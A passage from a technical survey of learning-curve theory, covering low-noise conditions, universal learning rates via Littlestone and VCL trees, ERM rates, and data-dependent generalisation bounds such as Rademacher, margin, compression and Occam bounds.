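A short argument about ERM gives the same exponent of 2/3. Suppose the class contains the best possible rule, and another hypothesis disagrees with it on a share v of the inputs. These disagreements add the least risk if they all fall where η is closest to one half. At most a share C·t^α of the inputs has η within t of one half, so the disagreements must extend to a distance of order v^(1/α) from one half, and the excess risk on most of these inputs is about that large. The total excess risk e is therefore at least of order v^(1 + 1/α), which means that v is at most of order e^(α/(1+α)). *Optimal exponential bounds on the accuracy of classification* (2011) proves that such an inequality is equivalent to the low-noise condition.

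The difference between the two training errors comes only from inputs on which the hypotheses disagree, so its standard deviation is at most √(v/n). ERM is likely to select the worse hypothesis only if chance differences of this size can exceed that hypothesis's excess risk e. Setting e equal to √(v/n), with v as large as the condition allows, gives e of order n^(−(1+α)/(2+α)).

Richer classes learn more slowly. Let ρ be a number between 0 and 1 such that the logarithm of the number of regions needed to approximate every possible decision region to within ε grows like ε^(−ρ). Smoother boundaries have a smaller ρ, and classes of finite VC dimension correspond to ρ near 0. Under the low-noise condition, versions of ERM then have an excess risk of order

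n^(−(1+α)/(2+α+αρ))

The table shows what this means for 10,000 examples, leaving out constants.

| α | Exponent for ρ near 0 | Excess risk | Exponent for ρ = ½ | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0.01 | 1/2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2/3 | 0.002 | 4/7 | 0.005 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0.0001 | 2/3 | 0.002 |

The entry of 0.0001 is slightly too low. Audibert and Tsybakov cite Massart and Nédélec's lower bound of order (log n)/n, which applies even when α is infinite and the class has finite VC dimension.

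### Estimating the probabilities first

A plug-in classifier estimates η from the data and predicts 1 wherever the estimate is at least one half. The usual analysis bounds its excess risk by twice the average error of the estimate, which typically falls more slowly than 1/√n. This bound includes even large errors that don't change the prediction, such as an estimate of 0.7 where η is 0.9. Audibert and Tsybakov took account of this and disproved the conjectures that plug-in classifiers generally converge more slowly than ERM and that no classifier can converge faster than 1/n.

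Their argument begins with the observation that a plug-in classifier differs from the best rule at x only if η(x) and its estimate lie on opposite sides of one half. The estimation error must then be at least |η(x) − ½|. They choose a small distance δ and split the inputs accordingly:

- Within δ of one half, a mistake costs at most 2δ, and the share of such inputs is at most C·δ^α. Even if the classifier gets all of them wrong, they add at most 2C·δ^(1+α) to the excess risk.
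- Further away, a mistake requires an estimation error above δ. For suitable estimators, the probability of this is at most of order exp(−c·a·δ²), where c is a constant and a acts as the number of examples that inform the estimate at x.

They then divide the inputs further away into bands, at distances from δ to 2δ, from 2δ to 4δ and so on. The excess risk from a mistake doubles from one band to the next, and the share of inputs may also grow, but the probability of a mistake falls so quickly that, with δ = 1/√a, the bands together contribute only about as much as the inputs near one half. The total excess risk is then of order a^(−(1+α)/2). For the evenly spread coins, a is the number of tosses and α = 1, which gives the 1/m above.

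The remaining step is to find a. Suppose there are k input features and η has smoothness s, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. Audibert and Tsybakov estimate η(x) by fitting a polynomial to the labels of examples near x. A wide neighbourhood contains more examples, but η varies more across it. The best compromise is a width of n^(−1/(2s+k)), which makes a equal to n^(2s/(2s+k)). The excess risk is then of order

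n^(−s(1+α)/(2s+k))

The low-noise condition multiplies the exponent by 1 + α, but the exponent can still be small when there are many features. With ten features, s = 1 and α = 1, it rises from 1/12 to 1/6. So even with low label noise, exponents can be as small as those measured for large neural networks. If η is much smoother, with s = 10 and the other values unchanged, the exponent is 2/3.

The exponent exceeds 1 if (α − 1)s is greater than k, but this happens only for unusual distributions. The theorem assumes that the density of the inputs stays above some positive constant wherever inputs occur. Under this assumption, Audibert and Tsybakov prove that the rate can't be faster than 1/n if η crosses one half in the interior of the region the inputs occupy. In their example of a faster rate, the inputs are spread evenly over a ball, and η is one half at the centre and lower everywhere else.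 The best rule then predicts 0 for every input, so the learner has no boundary to find. The example disproves the conjecture but has little relevance to ordinary classification.

Without the lower limit on density, the optimal exponent for smooth η is s(1+α)/(s(2+α)+k), which is always below 1. Even for very smooth η, it approaches only (1+α)/(2+α), the same exponent as for ERM. As with the rare coins, this is because the hardest inputs may now lie where examples are scarce.

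### Exponential rates need a gap between the classes

If η never comes within t₀ of one half, a plug-in classifier can make a mistake only where its estimate of η is off by more than t₀. The accuracy it needs therefore doesn't increase with the sample size n, and the width of the neighbourhoods can stay fixed. The number of examples in each neighbourhood then grows in proportion to n, and the probability of an error larger than t₀ falls exponentially. Audibert and Tsybakov prove an excess risk of at most C₄·exp(−C₅n), where the constants depend on t₀, the smoothness of η and the input density.

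The proof still needs η to have some smoothness, however little. A continuous η must take every value between ½ − t₀ and ½ + t₀ as it moves from one class to the other, so there must be a gap with no inputs between the classes. Thresholds on a line with evenly spread inputs have no such gap. Their labels are noiseless, so α is infinite, but η jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off and the error falls only like 1/n.

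This may help explain why the error fell exponentially in Cohn and Tesauro's majority task but not in their threshold task. The sum of fifty binary inputs is a whole number, so it can't fall between 25 and 26, whereas the sum of real-valued inputs can be arbitrarily close to 25. The theorem doesn't cover binary inputs, because it requires the inputs to have a density.

An exponential rate can also appear only after a very large number of examples. If the inputs are spread evenly over a ten-dimensional cube and each neighbourhood is a tenth as wide as the cube, a neighbourhood contains one ten-billionth of the inputs. The learner would need about ten billion examples to expect one in a given neighbourhood.

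In *Super-fast rates of convergence for Neural Networks Classifiers*, Tepakbong, Zhou and Zhou (2025) extend some of these results to deep networks. When η stays away from one half, they prove rates faster than any chosen power of n, provided η is smooth enough. The rate is exponential if the labels come from noisy predictions of a "teacher" network that the trained network can reproduce. But they assume that training finds a global minimum of a penalised squared error, which isn't guaranteed in practice, and that the smallest weights achieving the unpenalised minimum stay bounded as the data grow. *Multiclass learning with margin* (2022) generalises the gap condition to more than two classes.

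### When the best rule is outside the class

The low-noise condition describes the best possible rule, but a learner's class may not contain that rule. The Bernstein condition instead uses the best hypothesis in the class, f*, a distinction that Mehta and Williamson (2014) explain in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*. It requires constants B and β, with β between 0 and 1, such that every hypothesis f in the class satisfies

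E[(loss of f − loss of f*)²] ≤ B·(E[loss of f − loss of f*])^β

The left side is an upper limit on the variance of the excess loss, and the right side is a power of its mean. With two labels and a loss of 0 or 1, the left side is the share of inputs on which f and f* disagree. The condition therefore requires any hypothesis nearly as good as f* to make nearly the same predictions. It fails for every β above 0 if two hypotheses both have the lowest risk but predict differently.

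For bounded losses and classes that are not too large, the condition gives a rate of n^(−1/(2−β)), up to logarithms. If the class contains the best possible rule, the low-noise condition with exponent α corresponds to β = α/(1+α). Substituting this β into the rate gives the ERM exponents for ρ near 0.

van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues (2015), in *Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning*, show that many conditions of this kind are versions of a single one. Their central condition requires a number γ above zero such that, for every f in the class,

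E[ exp( γ·(loss of f* − loss of f) ) ] ≤ 1

This limits how often a worse hypothesis can look better by luck. Over any number of independent examples, the probability that f has a total loss at least r lower than f* is at most exp(−γr). Suppose the best possible rule is in the class and, at any input, at most 10 per cent of the labels contradict it. The condition then holds with γ = ln 9, or about 2.2, so the chance that a given f makes at least ten fewer mistakes than f* is below one in a billion.

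Mehta and Williamson turn the condition into an explicit bound for finite classes. For a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the excess risk of ERM is at most

6·max(1, 1/γ)·ln(|H|/δ)/n

For 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, this limit is 0.6 percentage points if at most 10 per cent of the labels are wrong at any input, compared with 4.6 points for the distribution-free guarantee. The limit rises to 1.5 points if up to 40 per cent may be wrong, and to 15 points at 49 per cent, which is worse than the distribution-free guarantee. With a million examples, the limit at 49 per cent falls to 0.15 points, while the distribution-free guarantee falls only to 0.46. A faster rate may therefore begin to help only in large samples.

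When γ may shrink as the excess risk of f approaches zero, the central condition also covers rates between 1/√n and 1/n. Van Erven and colleagues prove that, for bounded losses, this weaker form is equivalent to a general version of the Bernstein condition. The equivalence does not hold for unbounded losses. In one of their examples, the task is to estimate the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, and the loss is the negative log density. The expected excess risk of ERM is exactly 1/(2n) and the central condition holds, but the Bernstein condition with β = 1 fails because its left side becomes huge for hypotheses far worse than f*, which ERM easily avoids.

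### Learning fast without knowing α

A learner doesn't need to know α to benefit from it. Audibert and Tsybakov's classifier uses neighbourhoods of width n^(−1/(2s+k)), which depends on the smoothness and the number of features but not on α. ERM over a fixed class of finite VC dimension doesn't use α either, so the same procedure does better on an easier source.

Attaining the best rate is harder when the learner must also choose how rich a class to use. Tsybakov showed in 2004 that a combination of ERM solutions from several classes attains it, up to a logarithmic factor, without knowing α or ρ. Tsybakov and van de Geer (2005), in *Square Root Penalty*, achieved this kind of adaptation by penalising complexity. *Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (2014) criticises earlier algorithms for active learning, in which the learner chooses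 which examples to have labelled, for needing the noise level as an input.

But an engineer who doesn't know α and C can't use these rates to work out how many examples are enough. Bounds based on local Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the low-error part of a class can fit random labels, avoid this problem because they can be computed from the training data.

### Do real datasets satisfy the condition?

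Most datasets have only one label per input, which gives very little information about η at that input. In *Error-Bounded Correction of Noisy Labels* (2020), Zheng, Wu and colleagues therefore used a neural network's predicted probabilities in place of the true ones. They trained the network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and measured the difference between the probabilities of the two most likely classes for each image. The share of images with a difference of at most t was close to 0.23·t^1.04, with an r² of 0.99. This corresponds to an α of about 1. They wrote that they had seen no earlier check of the condition on real data.

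The evidence is weaker than the r² suggests. The condition concerns small values of t, but the fit covers values up to 0.9. Each share also includes all the images counted at smaller t, so the points are not independent. According to the fitted formula, only about 19 images in 10,000 have a difference below 0.01, which is a small sample for estimating an exponent.

The network may also be overconfident, which would make ambiguous images seem rarer than they are. *Probabilistic Label Spreading* (2026) compares an image classifier's outputs on CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10H, a set of repeated human labels for the CIFAR-10 test images. The classifier's probabilities were more concentrated on a single class than the human labels were, so people found the images more ambiguous than its outputs suggest.

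Repeated labels allow a more direct estimate. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) uses the share of people who choose a class as a noisy estimate of its probability, η. CIFAR-10H has roughly 50 labels per image, so when people split evenly between two classes, the share has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. That is too large to distinguish an η of 0.50 from one of 0.53, and reducing it to one point would take about 2,500 labels per image. The labels can show whether strongly disputed images are common, but not how quickly the proportion of inputs with η within a given distance of one half shrinks as that distance approaches zero, which is what α measures.

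In the theory, η describes the process that produced the dataset's own labels, so the crowd's answers can be used to estimate η well only if the crowd judges images the same way that process did. Results for small photographs also may not apply to other data, such as medical scans, where ambiguous cases could be more common.

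## What rates are possible when the distribution stays fixed as data grow?

The low-noise condition gives faster rates only for data sources that satisfy it. Bousquet and colleagues instead study universal guarantees, which hold for every distribution but with constants that may differ between distributions. They prove that only three rates are possible in the realisable case.

By their definition, a class is universally learnable at rate R if some learner has the following property. For every realisable distribution P, there are positive constants C and c such that, for all n,

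expected risk after n examples ≤ C·R(cn)

The constants C and c here can depend on the distribution P, whereas a distribution-free guarantee uses the same formula with one pair of constants for every distribution. In both cases the learner is chosen before P, so it must work without knowing the distribution. The constant c matters for exponential rates because it makes e^(−n) and e^(−n/1000) count as the same rate.

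The rate R is optimal if no learner can beat it, meaning that every learner has some realisable distribution on which its expected risk is at least C·R(cn) for infinitely many n. The distribution must be the same for all these n, so the worst case cannot change as the sample grows. In distribution-free bounds it does change, and Viering and Loog criticise using such bounds to justify power-law learning curves.

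### Three rates and nothing in between

In the realisable case, the optimal rate for every class of at least three hypotheses is e^(−n), 1/n or arbitrarily slow, provided the class meets a technical condition that nearly all classes used in practice satisfy. So no such class has an optimal rate of 1/n² or 1/√n.

Finite classes have exponential rates, by the earlier union-bound argument. A learner that fits its sample has an expected risk of at most |H|(1 − ε)^n, where ε is the smallest non-zero risk under P of any hypothesis in the class.

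No rate faster than exponential is possible for a class of three or more hypotheses, because any such class contains two that agree on one input and disagree on another. If each of these inputs has probability one half, a sample of n examples misses the second input with probability 2^(−n), and the learner then has to guess its label.

Thresholds on the line have an optimal rate of 1/n, the same as their distribution-free rate. The class of all measurable functions requires arbitrarily slow rates. The error of some learners, such as suitable nearest-neighbour methods, tends to zero on every realisable distribution. But for any learner and any rate that tends to zero, there is a distribution on which the error exceeds that rate at infinitely many sample sizes. For example, the rate could be 1/ln(ln n), which is still 0.30 at a trillion examples.

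These are still worst-case rates, since they describe the hardest fixed distribution for each class. Easier distributions allow faster learning. For example, if no inputs fall within some distance of the true cut-off, a learner that places its threshold midway between the closest examples with opposite labels has an expected error that falls exponentially as data grow.

### How an infinite tree rules out exponential rates

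Bousquet and colleagues use a game to find out which classes have exponential rates. In each round, an opponent names an input and the learner predicts its label. The opponent may then declare the prediction wrong if some hypothesis in the class agrees with all the labels announced so far.

A Littlestone tree describes a strategy for the opponent. Each node is an input with two branches, one for each label, and every finite path from the top agrees with some hypothesis in the class. If the tree is infinite, the opponent can force a mistake in every round, for ever. For thresholds on the line, the opponent can name ½, then ¼ or ¾ depending on the label, and keep halving the interval that contains the cut-off.

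The opponent can't force mistakes forever if the inputs and cut-offs are whole numbers. Suppose the opponent first names 1,000 and the learner predicts 0. If the opponent declares this wrong, the cut-off must be at most 1,000, and the opponent can then force at most nine more mistakes. A larger first number allows more mistakes, but still finitely many. The class therefore has Littlestone trees of every finite depth but no infinite one, and its optimal rate is exponential.

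An infinite tree rules out exponential rates because a hard distribution can be built from it. Starting at the top of the tree, a coin toss at each node decides which branch to follow. The first input on this path has probability ½, the second ¼, the third ⅛ and so on, and each input's label is given by the branch taken there. A sample of n examples typically reaches a depth of about log₂n, and the inputs below that have a total probability of about 1/n. The learner can only guess their labels, because each depends on a coin toss that the sample doesn't reveal. Averaged over all paths, the expected risk of any learner is at least about 0.36/n.

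Bousquet and colleagues deduce that for every learner, there is a single path on which its expected risk exceeds 1/(32n) at infinitely many sample sizes n. In the earlier table of rare inputs, each source had only one level of rarity, so its learning curve eventually fell exponentially. A source built from an infinite path has inputs at every level of rarity, so for any n, some input has a probability of about 1/n.

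If there is no infinite tree, the theory of infinite games gives the learner a strategy that makes only finitely many mistakes on any sequence of examples. This alone doesn't give an exponential rate, because the last mistake could come very late in an unlucky sample. Bousquet and colleagues therefore split the data into batches, train on each batch separately and take a majority vote.

Suppose a batch of 100 examples is enough to produce a perfect hypothesis at least three-quarters of the time. Splitting 10,000 examples gives 100 batches, and by Hoeffding's inequality the chance that half or more of them produce an imperfect hypothesis is below 4 in a million. With 20,000 examples, the chance is below 2 in 100 billion. The necessary batch size depends on the distribution, so the learner has to estimate it from the data.

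### What separates 1/n from arbitrarily slow

The second kind of tree, the VCL tree (for Vapnik, Chervonenkis and Littlestone), has a set of inputs at each node. The top node has one input, each node at the next level has two, and so on. Each node has a branch for every possible labelling of its inputs, so a node with ten inputs has 1,024 branches. Again, every finite path must agree with some hypothesis in the class.

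An infinite VCL tree makes arbitrarily slow rates unavoidable, because its sets grow without limit. Suppose one set on a random path contains 10,000 inputs that share 1 per cent of the probability. After a million examples, each of these inputs has turned up once on average, but the sample has still missed about 37 per cent of them. Guessing the labels of the missed inputs adds 0.18 percentage points to the risk, whereas 1/n is 0.0001 points. Larger sets further down the path can have the same effect at larger sample sizes, and we can choose their sizes and probabilities to make the error fall as slowly as we like.

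If a class has no infinite VCL tree, the learner can eventually find a number k and a rule that gives, for any k inputs, a labelling that never occurs. The data then behave as if they came from a class of VC dimension below k, so the algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth achieves an error of order k/n, where k depends on the distribution.

Neither tree is a test of whether the VC dimension is finite. Bousquet and colleagues give an example in which the inputs come in separate groups of size 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each hypothesis outputs 1 for some members of a single group and 0 for everything else. The VC dimension is infinite because the class can label a group of any size in every possible way, yet the optimal rate is exponential. A learner that outputs 1 only for inputs it has already seen labelled 1 makes mistakes only on inputs with that label that it has not yet seen. There are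 finitely many of these, and the chance of missing any one of them falls exponentially with the number of examples.

However, the exponential decay may take many examples to become useful. Suppose all the data come from one group of two million equally likely inputs with random labels. After a million examples, any learner's expected risk is still about 30 per cent.

Some less artificial classes also have exponential rates, such as linear classifiers with positive weights whose inputs are positive whole numbers. Linear classifiers on real-valued inputs have a rate of 1/n, so the same kind of boundary can be easier to learn when the inputs are discrete.

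### Learners that only fit the sample

In distribution-free theory, ERM attains the optimal realisable rate up to a logarithmic factor, but it can fall far short of the optimal universal rate. Hanneke and Xu (2024), in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization*, prove that when ERM converges in the realisable case, its universal rate is one of four: e^(−n), 1/n, (log n)/n or arbitrarily slow. Their analysis covers every way of choosing among the hypotheses that fit the sample, including the worst.

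ERM has an exponential rate only for finite classes. Consider thresholds at whole numbers again, and suppose every label is 0. No hypothesis in the class always outputs 0, but a high enough cut-off has error as close to 0 as we like. ERM may therefore put its cut-off just above the largest number in the sample. If each whole number k has probability 2^(−k), its expected risk after n examples is about 0.7/n. A learner that predicts 0 until it sees a 1 makes no mistakes on this source, and a version of that strategy learns exponentially fast on every realisable source.

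The logarithmic factor appears if each hypothesis outputs 1 for just one whole number. Suppose again that every label is 0, and that about 1,400 numbers are equally likely. After 10,000 examples, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them hasn't appeared. ERM may then choose the hypothesis that outputs 1 for that number, which has a risk of 0.07 per cent, about seven times 1/n. Hanneke and Xu show that a rate of (log n)/n requires a finite VC dimension and an infinite sequence of inputs that they call a star-eluder sequence. This sequence contains larger and larger sets of inputs. For each input in a set, some hypothesis is wrong on that input but right on the rest of the set and on everything before the set.

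If the VC dimension is infinite, some version of ERM converges arbitrarily slowly or not at all, even when another learner is exponentially fast. In an example from Bousquet and colleagues, the inputs are divided into groups of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each hypothesis outputs 1 for at least half the members of one group. Suppose every label is 0 and a group of about a million equally likely inputs has 10 per cent of the probability. Until the sample contains half the group, which takes about 7 million examples, ERM can return a hypothesis that outputs 1 for an unseen half. Its risk is then at least 5 per cent, while always predicting 0 gives no errors.

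### Noisy labels

With noisy labels, the rate describes how fast the expected excess risk over the best hypothesis in the class falls. *Universal rates of ERM for agnostic learning* (Hanneke and Xu, 2025) shows that only three rates are possible for ERM. The rate is exponential for finite classes. For infinite classes of finite VC dimension it is o(n^(−1/2)), so on every distribution the excess risk becomes negligible compared with 1/√n as n grows. If the VC dimension is infinite, the rate is arbitrarily slow or worse.

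This is only slightly better than the distribution-free rate. For any rate faster than 1/√n, such as 1/(√n·ln(ln n)), there is a distribution on which ERM exceeds it at infinitely many sample sizes. The factor ln(ln n) is only 3.3 when n is a trillion. For these classes, an exponent larger than one half therefore requires a further assumption, such as low label noise.

Hanneke and Moran (2026), in *A Theory of Universal Agnostic Learning*, find the optimal rates when the learner doesn't have to be ERM. For infinite classes, the rate depends on the same two trees. If the class has no infinite Littlestone tree, the rate is almost exponential, e^(−o(n)). A learner can attain e^(−n/ln n), for example, but no learner has an exponential rate on every distribution. If the class has an infinite Littlestone tree but no infinite VCL tree, the rate is o(n^(−1/2)). If it has an infinite VCL tree, the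 rate is arbitrarily slow.

The table shows how these results apply to the examples. "Best" means the optimal learner, and "ERM" means the worst way of choosing among hypotheses with the lowest training error.

| Class | Best, realisable | ERM, realisable | Best, agnostic | ERM, agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite, at least three hypotheses | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) | e^(−n) |
| Thresholds at whole numbers | e^(−n) | 1/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
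| Label 1 for a single whole number | e^(−n) | (log n)/n | e^(−o(n)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Thresholds on the line | 1/n | 1/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Linear classifiers in the plane | 1/n | (log n)/n | o(n^(−1/2)) | o(n^(−1/2)) |
| Label 1 for at least half of one group | e^(−n) | Arbitrarily slow | e^(−o(n)) | Arbitrarily slow |
| All classifiers on the whole numbers | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow | Arbitrarily slow |

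A learner with the best universal rate may have a poor distribution-free guarantee. Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel (2026), in *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation*, study this conflict for predicting a number between 0 and 1 with squared error as the loss. With M candidate predictors and n examples, any method that selects just one candidate has a worst-case excess risk of order √(ln M/n). Averaging several candidates can reduce this to order ln M/n. For 1,000 candidates and 10,000 examples, this is a reduction from 0.026 to 0.0007, ignoring constants.

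But on any fixed distribution, ERM finds the best candidate exponentially fast, while several averaging methods don't. Høgsgaard and colleagues prove that one averaging method, Q-aggregation, has both guarantees for a finite set of candidates. They also prove that no method can fully achieve both for a countably infinite set.

### Prices and multiple labels

*On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to a seller choosing a price. The seller knows the highest price that each of n past buyers would have paid, and wants to maximise the average revenue from future buyers.

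The usual worst case for 100 past buyers is a market in which nearly everyone would pay at most 1, but one buyer in 10,000 would pay a million. A price of a million earns an average of 100 per buyer, while a price of 1 earns only 1. But in 99 per cent of samples, none of the 100 buyers would pay more than 1, so the seller can't tell that the rare buyers exist. If the market stays the same and the seller collects data on 100,000 buyers, the chance of missing the rare ones falls to about 1 in 22,000. Hanneke and colleagues prove that whenever the most each buyer would pay takes one of finitely many values, choosing the price that would have earned the most from past buyers converges at an exponential rate.

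This rule can fail if there are infinitely many possible values, even if all are whole numbers. In one of their examples, the limits are 1 and powers of 4. A price of 1 earns 1 per buyer, and every higher price earns at most 0.5. But a sample of 4^k buyers has a fixed chance of containing at least two whose limit is 4^k, in which case that price appears to earn at least 2 per buyer. The rule therefore keeps choosing bad prices however large the sample is. A rule that accepts a higher price only if it beats all lower ones by some margin has an almost exponential rate.

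If the limits can be any real numbers up to some maximum, the optimal rate is o(n^(−1/2)). With no maximum, the optimal rate is nearly 1/√n if some price earns the highest possible revenue, and arbitrarily slow if revenue only approaches that level as the price increases.

The three-way classification also holds for problems with more than two labels. *Universal Rates for Multiclass Learning* (Hanneke, Moran and Zhang, 2023) allows a countably infinite set of labels and finds exponential, nearly 1/n and arbitrarily slow rates, with a different tree in place of the VCL tree. *Marginal-Nonuniform Multiclass Learning* (Brukhim, Hanneke and colleagues, 2026) studies a stronger guarantee than a universal one, in which the constants can depend on the distribution of the inputs but not on the rule that labels them. The possible rates are again exponential, 1/n and arbitrarily slow.

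### What the constants hide

A universal rate describes how the error falls as n tends to infinity, and may not be useful at the sample sizes in an experiment. Cohn and Tesauro's majority task is a good test of this. Its fifty binary inputs have 2^50 possible combinations, about 10^15, so linear classifiers can produce only finitely many functions of them. The finite-class theorem therefore gives an exponential rate.

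If all combinations are equally likely, the smallest non-zero risk is 2^(−50), because some linear classifier disagrees with majority on just one combination. The bound |H|(1 − ε)^n then halves only once every 8 × 10^14 examples or so. Since there are more than 2^1,000 different linear classifiers on these inputs, the bound doesn't drop below 1 until about 10^18 examples. At 500 examples it guarantees nothing and the distribution-free bound of d/n gives about 10 per cent, although the measured error already appeared to be falling exponentially by then.

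Bousquet and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that error can fall much faster than distribution-free theory suggests. The experiments support that claim for the majority task, but the finite-class proof doesn't explain the measured curve. The proof covers every classifier that fits the sample, including any that are wrong on one combination in 10^15, which no experiment could distinguish from a perfect classifier.

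In the real-valued threshold task, the simulated inputs also have finitely many possible values, because a computer stores each one with limited precision. Strictly speaking, this task therefore has an exponential rate too, although its measured error fell like 1/n. For thresholds on a line with evenly spread 32-bit inputs, the error falls like 1/n until the sample approaches 4 billion examples, and only then falls exponentially. The infinite class is therefore the better model at ordinary sample sizes.

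A neural network with a fixed number of 32-bit weights belongs to a finite class, so ERM over that class has an exponential rate for classification, with or without label noise. Every such network has this rate, however slowly its error falls at practical sample sizes, so the rate can't explain why one network learns faster than another.

The theory identifies the classes for which the error can fall exponentially on every distribution, and it shows why discrete and continuous inputs can lead to different learning curves. To predict the error at a particular sample size, we would also need the constants C and c.

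Bousquet, Moran and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Grained Distribution-Dependent Learning Curves*, determine part of what is missing for the realisable case. They define the VCL dimension, v, as the largest number for which the class has an infinite tree with v inputs at every node. If v is finite, some learner has an expected risk of at most

A·v/n + C·e^(−cn)

Here A is the same for all classes and distributions, while C and c depend on both. The first term can't be improved by more than a constant factor, because for every learner there is a fixed distribution on which its expected risk is at least of order v/n at infinitely many sample sizes. If v is zero, only the exponential term remains.

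The VCL dimension v is never larger than the VC dimension and can be much smaller. Combining thresholds on the line with the first example of groups gives a class with infinite VC dimension but v = 1. For linear classifiers, v is of the same order as the number of features, so in the long run the rate improves on the distribution-free bound by at most a constant factor.

The exponential term may still dominate at any sample size an engineer can obtain, and its constants, C and c, are usually unknown. Hanneke and colleagues show that in the pricing problem with finitely many values, C and c depend on the largest value and on the difference in revenue between the best price and the second best. The seller doesn't know that difference before collecting the data.

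## How tight are bounds computed from the training data?

Data-dependent bounds can be computed from the sample alone, whereas universal rates usually have unknown constants. Like the VC bound, they hold for every distribution, but they are smaller when the observed data make learning easy. For a few neural networks, including one with 4 billion parameters, these bounds now come within about ten percentage points of the measured accuracy, though they often apply to a compressed version of the network rather than the original.

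### Fitting random labels

Rademacher complexity measures how well a hypothesis class can fit random labels on the observed inputs. We keep the n inputs, replace their labels with fair coin tosses, and look for the hypothesis that matches the tosses best. If we write both the tosses σ and the predictions h(x) as −1 or +1, the definition is

R̂ = E[ max over h in H of (σ₁h(x₁) + … + σₙh(xₙ))/n ]

This equals 1 − 2e, where e is the lowest error on the random labels, averaged over the tosses. A single hypothesis gets half of them wrong on average, so its R̂ is 0. A class that can fit every labelling has an R̂ of 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis in the class satisfies

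gap ≤ R̂ + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

The proof again compares the training sample with an imaginary second one. Both come from the same distribution, so tossing a coin for each pair of examples to decide whether to swap them changes nothing on average. A hypothesis can do much better on one sample than on the other only if its errors happen to match the coin tosses.

Suppose a class can label any set of points in every possible way, so its VC dimension is infinite, but a sample of 10,000 examples contains only ten distinct inputs, each appearing 1,000 times. The best hypothesis predicts the majority of the random labels at each input, which gives an R̂ of 0.025. With δ = 0.05, the gap is at most 6.6 percentage points. This bound doesn't assume that the source has only ten inputs. If all 10,000 inputs had been different, R̂ would have been 1 and the bound vacuous.

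R̂ still covers hypotheses with high error that no sensible learner would return. Local Rademacher complexity leaves most of them out. *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN* (2025) uses it in a bound for transformers, the networks behind current language models, and describes it as a restriction to hypotheses whose losses have bounded variance.

We can apply the restriction repeatedly. In a realisable problem with VC dimension d, the hypotheses with risk at most r have a complexity of about √(rd/n), ignoring constants and logarithms, because rare errors fluctuate less. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, starting from r = 1 limits the learner's risk to 0.032. Discarding every hypothesis with a higher risk and repeating the calculation gives 0.0056, then 0.0024. The limits approach d/n = 0.001, the positive solution of r = √(rd/n).

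With noisy labels, r stands for excess risk instead. Under the Bernstein condition with exponent β, the variance is at most of order r^β, and the same argument gives the earlier fast rate, (d/n)^(1/(2−β)). Here, computing the bound doesn't require knowing β.

### Wide margins

A linear classifier adds up weighted features and predicts the sign of the total. If the weight vector has length 1, the size of the total is the input's distance from the decision boundary, called its margin. If every input vector has length at most 1, then the sum of n of them with random signs has an average length of at most √n, because the vectors largely cancel. The Rademacher complexity of the totals is therefore at most 1/√n, however many features there are.

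To turn this into a bound on the error rate, we choose a margin γ in advance. We count a training example as an error unless it lies on the correct side of the boundary by at least γ. With probability at least 1 − δ,

risk ≤ share of such errors + 2/(γ√n) + 3·√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

With 10,000 examples, γ = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add 14 percentage points. They add the same amount even with a million features, for which the VC bound would be vacuous. If the data don't allow a wide margin, many examples count as errors and the bound is high.

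Norm-based bounds measure a neural network's complexity by the magnitude of its weight matrices. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) calculated one such bound on the error rate of two image classifiers. It was 310 million per cent on MNIST and about 4 × 10²¹ per cent on CIFAR-10. They attribute the looseness to the usual training loss, which drives the weights to large values.

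### Rebuilding a classifier from a few examples

A support vector machine is a linear classifier with the widest possible margin. Training it on only certain examples, called support vectors, produces the same boundary as training it on all the data. The other examples therefore resemble a fresh test set, except that the algorithm used all the data to determine which examples to keep. The union bound can account for this by covering every possible choice.

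If k of the n training examples are enough to rebuild the classifier, there are at most as many possible classifiers as ways to pick k examples from n. With 100 support vectors among 10,000 examples, this is about e^557. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the other 9,900 examples, its risk is at most 5.7 per cent with 95% confidence. With only ten support vectors, the bound falls to 0.9 per cent. These bounds hold even if the learner doesn't know in advance how many support vectors it will need.

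This is sample compression, which Littlestone and Warmuth introduced in 1986. Bazinet and colleagues say it can also apply to learners such as decision trees and perceptrons. For neural networks they use Pick-To-Learn, which trains the network on a small set of examples and keeps adding those it handles worst.

### Paying for the description of one model

The simple bound for finite classes gives each hypothesis an equal share, δ/|H|, of the allowed probability of failure. The shares don't have to be equal. Before seeing the data, we can assign each hypothesis a number P(h), as long as these numbers add up to at most 1, and give h a share of δ·P(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that h has a gap above ε is at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δ·P(h) and applying the union bound gives, for every hypothesis at once,

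gap ≤ √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

Langford calls this the Occam's razor bound. If P is the same for every hypothesis, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, as before. A more useful P comes from a file format that encodes each hypothesis as a string of bits, where no string is the start of another. In any such format, the values of 2^(−length) add up to at most 1, so we can use them as P. For a model that takes b bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then b·ln 2, so the bound depends on the compressed size of the chosen model instead of the logarithm of the size of the class.

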